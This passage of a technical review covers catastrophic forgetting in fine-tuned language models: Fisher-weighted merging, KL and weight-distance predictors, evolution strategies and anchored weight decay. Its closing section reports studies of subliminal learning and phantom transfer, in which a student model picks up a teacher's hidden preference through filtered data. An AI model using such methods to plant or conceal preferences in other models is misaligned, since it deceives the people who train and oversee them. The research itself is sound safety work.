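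θᵢ = [αF*ᵢθ*ᵢ + (1 − α)F₀ᵢθ₀ᵢ] / [αF*ᵢ + (1 − α)F₀ᵢ]

where F₀ comes from the starting model on old data and F* from the trained model on new data. With α = 0.5, a weight whose Fisher value is nine times larger for the old data moves only a tenth of the way to its new value.

In the two-loss example, this method is ideal. Setting F₀ = g and F* = h moves each weight hᵢ/(hᵢ + μgᵢ) of the way, with μ = (1 − α)/α. One training run then yields the same curve as EWC with exact Fisher values. However, the method requires a second set of Fisher values, which EWC doesn't need because training itself accounts for the new task's curvature.

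The formula fails for weights whose Fisher values are close to zero in both models, since it then divides one near-zero number by another. Matena and Raffel use the value from one chosen model in these cases and report that the choice had little effect.

They tested the method by mixing an image model's weights from before and after fine-tuning at eleven ratios. Fisher weighting gave a significantly better trade-off than plain averaging. At the ratio with the best accuracy on unusual images, it scored about one point higher on ImageNet. For each of three language datasets, they also merged five BERT models that other people had fine-tuned on that dataset. Fisher weighting beat plain averaging on all three, but each merge involved only one task, so there was no old skill to forget.

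Marouf and colleagues used a version of this formula to set the separate mixing ratios in their image experiments. Unlike EWC, it does not constrain training, so the weights can move freely during each task, and the Fisher values then determine how much of that movement to keep. Their method stores only the previous task's Fisher values.

The best way to calculate the Fisher may differ between merging and penalties. *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces* (2023) reports that the empirical Fisher, which uses the dataset's labels, worked better for merging than the true Fisher. For EWC, van de Ven found that the true Fisher worked slightly better.

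### Gradient mismatch

*Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching* (Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues, 2023) derives the difference between an averaged model and one trained on all the data together. At the end of training, the gradient of each model's loss balances the gradient of its penalty. Combining these equations shows that the difference depends on how much the gradient of each model's loss changes between that model's weights and the jointly trained weights. If the gradients don't change, the average equals the jointly trained model.

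They estimate the change as curvature times distance and correct the average for it. The correction has a useful consequence for a single model trained with EWC. In the two-loss example with exact Fisher values, multiplying each weight's displacement after a run at λ = 1 by

(hᵢ + gᵢ)/(hᵢ + λgᵢ)

gives the result of training again at any other λ. For h = 4 and g = 1, the first run moves the weight 0.8 of the way. To get the result for λ = 4, we multiply by 0.625, which gives 0.5, as a new run would. If this held approximately for a language model, EWC would no longer need a separate run for each penalty strength. Daheim and colleagues did not test this use.

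Their experiments suggest that curvature often adds little. They trained RoBERTa, an early language model, on film reviews, fine-tuned copies of it on four other review datasets and merged them. Average accuracy was 94.1% with plain averaging, 94.3% with Fisher weighting and 94.5% with their correction, compared with 95.0% for training on all the data together. *Fishers for Free?* repeated the set-up and also found plain averaging to be a strong baseline, with curvature-based merges only slightly ahead. In all five datasets, though, the task is to judge whether a review is positive, so their curvatures are probably similar, and plain averaging is close to ideal when curvatures are similar.

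Daheim and colleagues tested less similar tasks on GPT-2. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights to make the model less toxic. Plain subtraction raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 24.9 to 30.3. With the curvature correction, it rose only to 26.9, and slightly fewer of the model's answers were toxic. On the larger GPT-J, perplexity barely changed with either method. So curvature information can protect a generative model's general language ability, but this benefit appeared only in GPT-2.

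### What the explanations predict for EWC

The explanations disagree about how a carefully tuned EWC should compare with plain averaging.

| Explanation | Evidence from language models | Prediction for EWC |
|---|---|---|
| Similar curvatures | Indirect, from merging related classifiers | Ties if its Fisher values are accurate, loses if they are poor or interactions matter |
| Different curvatures | Indirect, from GPT-2 | Wins if its Fisher values are accurate |
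| Diverse features | Layer averaging, which overfitting could also explain | None, because the theory includes no penalty |
| Less overfitting | The same layer experiment | Gains some of the same benefit |
| Cheaper search | No comparison with equal budgets | Catches up as the developer trains more runs |
| Timing of the pull | One comparison of merging schedules | Depends on the curvatures |

Plain averaging does badly when the two tasks depend on different weights, so different curvatures would explain a win for EWC but not the result Lin and colleagues reported. Similar curvatures would explain why averaging beat L2 in their experiments, and would leave EWC little room to do better. The flaws in that comparison offer a simpler explanation. The penalized models imitated a fixed set of answers, while the averaged model came from the full RLHF run.

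Measuring both sets of Fisher values on one RLHF run would be a useful first test and need little compute. If they were nearly proportional, a developer could reasonably skip EWC and average the weights instead. If they differed widely, Fisher-weighted averaging of the same run would show whether the difference matters, before anyone did a series of penalized runs.

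## Does distance in weight space predict what a model forgets?

Weight-space penalties are based on the assumption that a model forgets less if its weights move less. In the two-loss calculation, though, the damage also depended on the old loss's curvature along each weight. Moving one unit along a weight with curvature 100 does as much damage as moving ten units along a weight with curvature 1. If training methods move a model in different directions, distance alone could be a poor guide to forgetting.

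### Changes in outputs and changes in weights

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, some with SFT and some with GRPO. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their earlier skills, even without a KL penalty. To explain this difference, Shenfeld et al. looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting whatever the training method.

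A systematic search with language models would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used a small image network. They pretrained it on pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. In the digit task, ParityMNIST, any even digit is a correct answer to a picture of an even digit. They then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting for each measurement. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

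| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence of outputs | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence of outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 distance between weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| L1 distance between weights | 0.34 |

Forward KL here is KL(π₀‖π), averaged over inputs from the new task, where π₀ is the starting model and π is the trained one. Measuring it therefore requires no old data.

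These figures all come from the small network. In the language-model experiments, the fit for forward KL was weaker, with an R² of 0.71. The table also leaves out plain L2 distance between weights, the distance that L2-SP penalizes. L2 distance between outputs predicted forgetting no better than Fisher-weighted distance between weights, so output measures aren't always better than weight measures.

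The result for Fisher weighting is the most damaging to EWC. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher on inputs from the old task, as EWC does. For small moves, a Fisher-weighted distance approximates the KL divergence on those inputs, so it should have tracked forgetting closely. The moves may have been too large for the approximation, or interactions between weights may have mattered. A row for KL on the old inputs would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the table doesn't include one.

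### Why reinforcement learning changes outputs less

GRPO trains on answers that the current model generates, so it mostly raises the probability of answers the model already gives fairly often. SFT pulls the model toward whatever answers the dataset contains.

Suppose the starting model is given a picture of a 4 and assigns a probability of 50% to "4", 2.5% to each of the other four even digits, and 40% to the odd digits combined. If any even digit counts as correct, the smallest change that makes every answer correct is to drop the odd digits and scale up the rest in proportion. The KL divergence of the new outputs from the old ones is then −ln 0.6, or 0.51. A model trained to answer "0" for every even digit would also score 100%, but its divergence would be −ln 0.025, or 3.69.

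Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by using SFT to train the small network on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the choice of labels mattered more than the algorithm.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models. SFT caused much more forgetting than GRPO, even when it used only correct answers written by the starting model. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts removed most of the forgetting. SFT on the answers produced during a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

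The last result is relevant to the RLHF comparison by Lin and colleagues, in which the penalized models were trained to imitate a fixed set of answers from an earlier run. If this kind of imitation causes little forgetting, the flaw in that comparison may be less serious than it looks. However, Chen, Razin and colleagues used tasks whose answers a program can check, rather than a learned reward model.

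### A weaker link in language models

Chen, Razin and colleagues also checked whether KL divergence predicted forgetting in their own experiments. Across two small models, three training methods and three target tasks, the correlation coefficient was 0.52. Its square is 0.27, but 0.52 itself isn't directly comparable with the R² values of 0.96 and 0.71.

Pooling the tasks explains part of the difference. The SFT models trained on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, had KL values of about 800 to 1,250. Those trained on MMLU had values of 3 to 48, yet some of them forgot just as much. KL adds up over the tokens of an answer, so longer answers may account for the larger values. Calculating the correlation separately for each task from the published figures gives a different picture:

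| Target task | Correlation between KL and forgetting |
|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 0.75 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.90 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 0.90 |
| All three together | 0.52 |

Each of the separate correlations uses only six models, and most of the pattern comes from GRPO having both low KL and little forgetting. KL was much worse at ranking the two kinds of SFT, one trained on answers from the starting model and the other on answers from a larger model. In four of the six comparisons between them, the model with the higher KL forgot less.

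### Why a poor predictor can still make a useful penalty

The same problem with pooling applies to distance in weight space. In this invented example, one method moves the model in directions that strongly affect its old skills, and another moves it in directions that hardly affect them.

| Method | Distance moved in three runs | Points forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 8, 18 |
| B | 10, 20, 30 | 1, 4, 9 |

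Within either SFT or reinforcement learning, halving the distance would remove three quarters of the forgetting, even though distance and forgetting are almost uncorrelated across all six runs (−0.08). A developer has usually chosen a training method already and wants to know how increasing λ will affect it, which can't be inferred from a correlation across both methods.

A penalty changes the direction in which the weights move as well as the distance, because it holds back the weights that the new task needs least. So measuring how far unpenalized models moved can't show how a penalty would affect forgetting. The direct test is to vary the penalty strength λ within one method and compare forgetting at equal new-task performance, as Scholz and colleagues did for EWC in translation.

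A good predictor of forgetting also need not make a useful penalty. Chen, Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with and without its usual KL penalty, and the trade-off was similar in every case except Llama models trained on instruction following. Training on the model's own answers had already kept the KL divergence small, so the penalty had little further effect.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* that a KL penalty toward the starting model's outputs can also hinder learning, because it keeps opposing the task's gradient when the new task requires very different outputs. They instead train the model in rounds, each time toward a mixture of its current outputs and those of an ordinary SFT model. Ordinary SFT on synthetic mathematics and medical calculations lowered performance on other skills by over 53%, while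 their method kept the drop below 5%.

Their own analysis shows that if each round fitted its target exactly, the model's outputs on the training prompts would eventually match the SFT model's. The number of rounds may therefore matter as much as the mixture, similar to how early stopping matters in plain fine-tuning.

### Random movement in evolution strategies

The clearest case for penalizing distance comes from evolution strategies (ES), a way to train a model without computing gradients. At each step, the program makes a number of copies of the model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and scores their answers. It then moves the weights toward the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

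θ ← θ + α(1/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Here α is the learning rate, not a mixing ratio. N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, and Zᵢ is that copy's reward, rescaled so that the average copy scores zero.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown with evolutionary strategies (ES) and with GRPO. Peak accuracy was similar, at 53.0% for ES and 56.4% for GRPO. After 500 steps, the ES model had moved about 1,000 times as far from its starting weights as the GRPO model. The ES model's score on HellaSwag, an everyday-reasoning test, fell by roughly 10% from its best level, while the GRPO model's score stayed stable.

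The timing is more informative than the comparison with GRPO. The ES model made nearly all its gains on Countdown in about the first 200 steps, but its weights kept moving after that and its HellaSwag score kept falling. This evidence comes from one model and one test of old skills, and it doesn't prove that distance caused the forgetting.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, attribute the extra distance to a random walk. Most directions in weight space have almost no effect on the reward, so in those directions the scores are noise and the weights move at random. After T steps, the weights should have moved a distance of about α√(dT/N), where d is the number of weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps for each, α = 0.00075 and N = 30. Taking d as 4 billion gives the predictions below.

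| After task | Random walk prediction | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Countdown | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 2, mathematics | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 3, chemistry | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 4, yes/no reading questions | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula predicts the distance to within 1% without using any information about the tasks or the rewards. Almost all of the movement was therefore random, and the part due to learning was too small to noticeably affect the total distance.

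By the end, the ES model had moved 94 times as far as the GRPO model. If the loss on old tasks were quadratic and both models had moved in equally harmful directions, that loss would have risen about 8,800 times as much for ES. In fact, ES lost 3.7 points on MMLU and gained 2.2 on IFEval, while GRPO gained 0.8 on MMLU and lost 1.3 on IFEval. Hoy and colleagues also moved the model by set distances along each method's direction. Per unit of distance, GRPO's direction damaged the held-out skills more than ES's, which did about as much damage as a random direction.

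Distance also didn't determine whether these models could be mixed. The ES and GRPO updates were nearly at right angles to each other, but models with weights on the straight line between the two had accuracies close to or above those expected from the endpoints.

Both studies note that ES changes nearly every weight, whereas GRPO appears to leave most of them unchanged. Abdi and colleagues suggest that this helps GRPO preserve old skills. But Shenfeld and colleagues traced similarly sparse updates in their own runs to storing weights in bfloat16. Near 0.20, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.001 apart, so rounding erases an update of 0.0001. Training in float32 gave the same performance without the sparsity. Rounding could also erase the pull of a weak L2 penalty if a developer keeps the weights only in bfloat16.

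### Adding a pull toward the starting weights

In response to reports of forgetting under ES, Cognizant (2026), a technology company whose researchers work on the method, introduced anchored weight decay. It adds a pull toward the starting weights to each ES update. If u is the displacement from the start and ĝ is the direction that ES estimates, the step becomes

u ← (1 − αλ)u + αĝ

*Preventing Forgetting in LLM Training with Evolution Strategies* uses the decoupled L2 penalty with evolution strategies in place of Adam. According to the abstract, this stabilized performance on earlier tasks and preserved performance on the new one. The abstract also describes the forgetting as drift, because scores on earlier tasks often recovered during training, and reports that reinforcement learning can cause it too.

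A rough calculation shows why a mild pull can be enough. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, a random walk adds 75 to the squared distance at every step. If each step also removes 1% of the displacement, the distance levels off at about 61, instead of reaching 173 after 400 steps and continuing to grow. Averaging out the noise to get the same reduction would take about 240 copies per step instead of 30, or about eight times the computation. This fits the abstract's claim that anchored weight decay gives benefits comparable to those of much larger populations with much less computation.

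Averaging the final weights with the starting weights could also bring the distance down to 61, but α would have to be 0.35, which would remove 65% of the useful movement. With a pull during training, the reward can restore the movement that the task needs, but nothing restores the random part. In theory, a penalty should therefore work better for ES than a single average at the end. The advantage should be smaller for PPO or GRPO, which follow gradients and move much less at random.

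*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gives a more general bound. If ĝ is never longer than Γ and αλ is at most 1, the displacement can't exceed Γ/λ, however long training lasts. Without the pull, the bound is αΓT, which grows with every step. According to the paper, limiting random movement doesn't show that the remaining directions are safe.

### Penalties and hidden preferences

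Keeping a model close to its aligned starting weights should help it retain good habits, such as refusing harmful requests. A model can forget these habits just as it forgets other skills, and *Retaining by Doing* includes two sets of safety prompts in its tests of forgetting. It is less clear that a penalty helps when the training data itself teaches unwanted behaviour.

Feng and colleagues studied this with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. They told a teacher model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that it loved cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded answers containing anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. They then asked this student to name its favourite animal.

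In a related set-up called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference for something such as Catholicism answers ordinary requests. Filters remove every answer that refers to the preference, and the student model, here Gemma-3-4B-IT, trains on the rest.

The penalty increased these side effects, although one might expect it to suppress them. The table shows the percentage of the student's answers that named the teacher's preference.

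| Student | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, rank-128 adapter | 0 | 80 | 78 |
| Catholicism, rank-256 adapter | 26 | 38 | 52 |
| Catholicism, full fine-tuning | 14 | 19 | 21 |

The adapter penalties acted on the LoRA factors, so only the last row tests L1 and L2 penalties toward the starting weights, which is the form most of the experiments on forgetting used. The effect in that row was slight.

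The large effects probably arise because decay on the factors concentrates an update in a few directions. In the cat experiment, the L2 penalty reduced the effective number of directions from 36.6 to 1.4. Keeping only the strongest direction in each weight matrix still gave 72% cats. The preference seems to be a simple change that fits into one direction, so a penalty that favours such changes makes the student more likely to learn it. L2-SP did not concentrate the update, which may be why it had so little effect in full fine-tuning.

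The L1 result doesn't fit this explanation as well. With an L1 penalty, the cat student's update still had 21 effective directions, but the student named cats slightly more often than the L2 student did. But the strongest direction accounted for most of the preference here too.

The figures in the table come from single runs, and Feng and colleagues chose the penalty strengths that transferred the preference most strongly. The figures therefore show how much a penalty can amplify a hidden preference, not how much it typically does. A developer who chose the penalty strength to preserve old skills might see a smaller effect, or none.

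Constraining outputs didn't reliably prevent the transfer either. In a third set-up, Feng and colleagues trained students with DPO on preference pairs selected to favour owls. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16, which holds the student's outputs closer to those of the starting model, made owls more common in the student's stories and improved its accuracy on unseen pairs. At β = 0.64, accuracy improved further, but some or all of the increase in owls disappeared.

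Feng and colleagues also cite research with contrary results. In one case, a KL penalty toward the original model kept misaligned behaviour confined to a narrow task. The penalty's success may depend on whether the unwanted behaviour requires a large change in the outputs that the penalty covers. A preference for cats hardly alters how a model continues a list of numbers, so a penalty on those outputs would do little to prevent it. EWC would have a similar limit if the text used to estimate its Fisher values never involved the preference, but Feng and colleagues did not test EWC.
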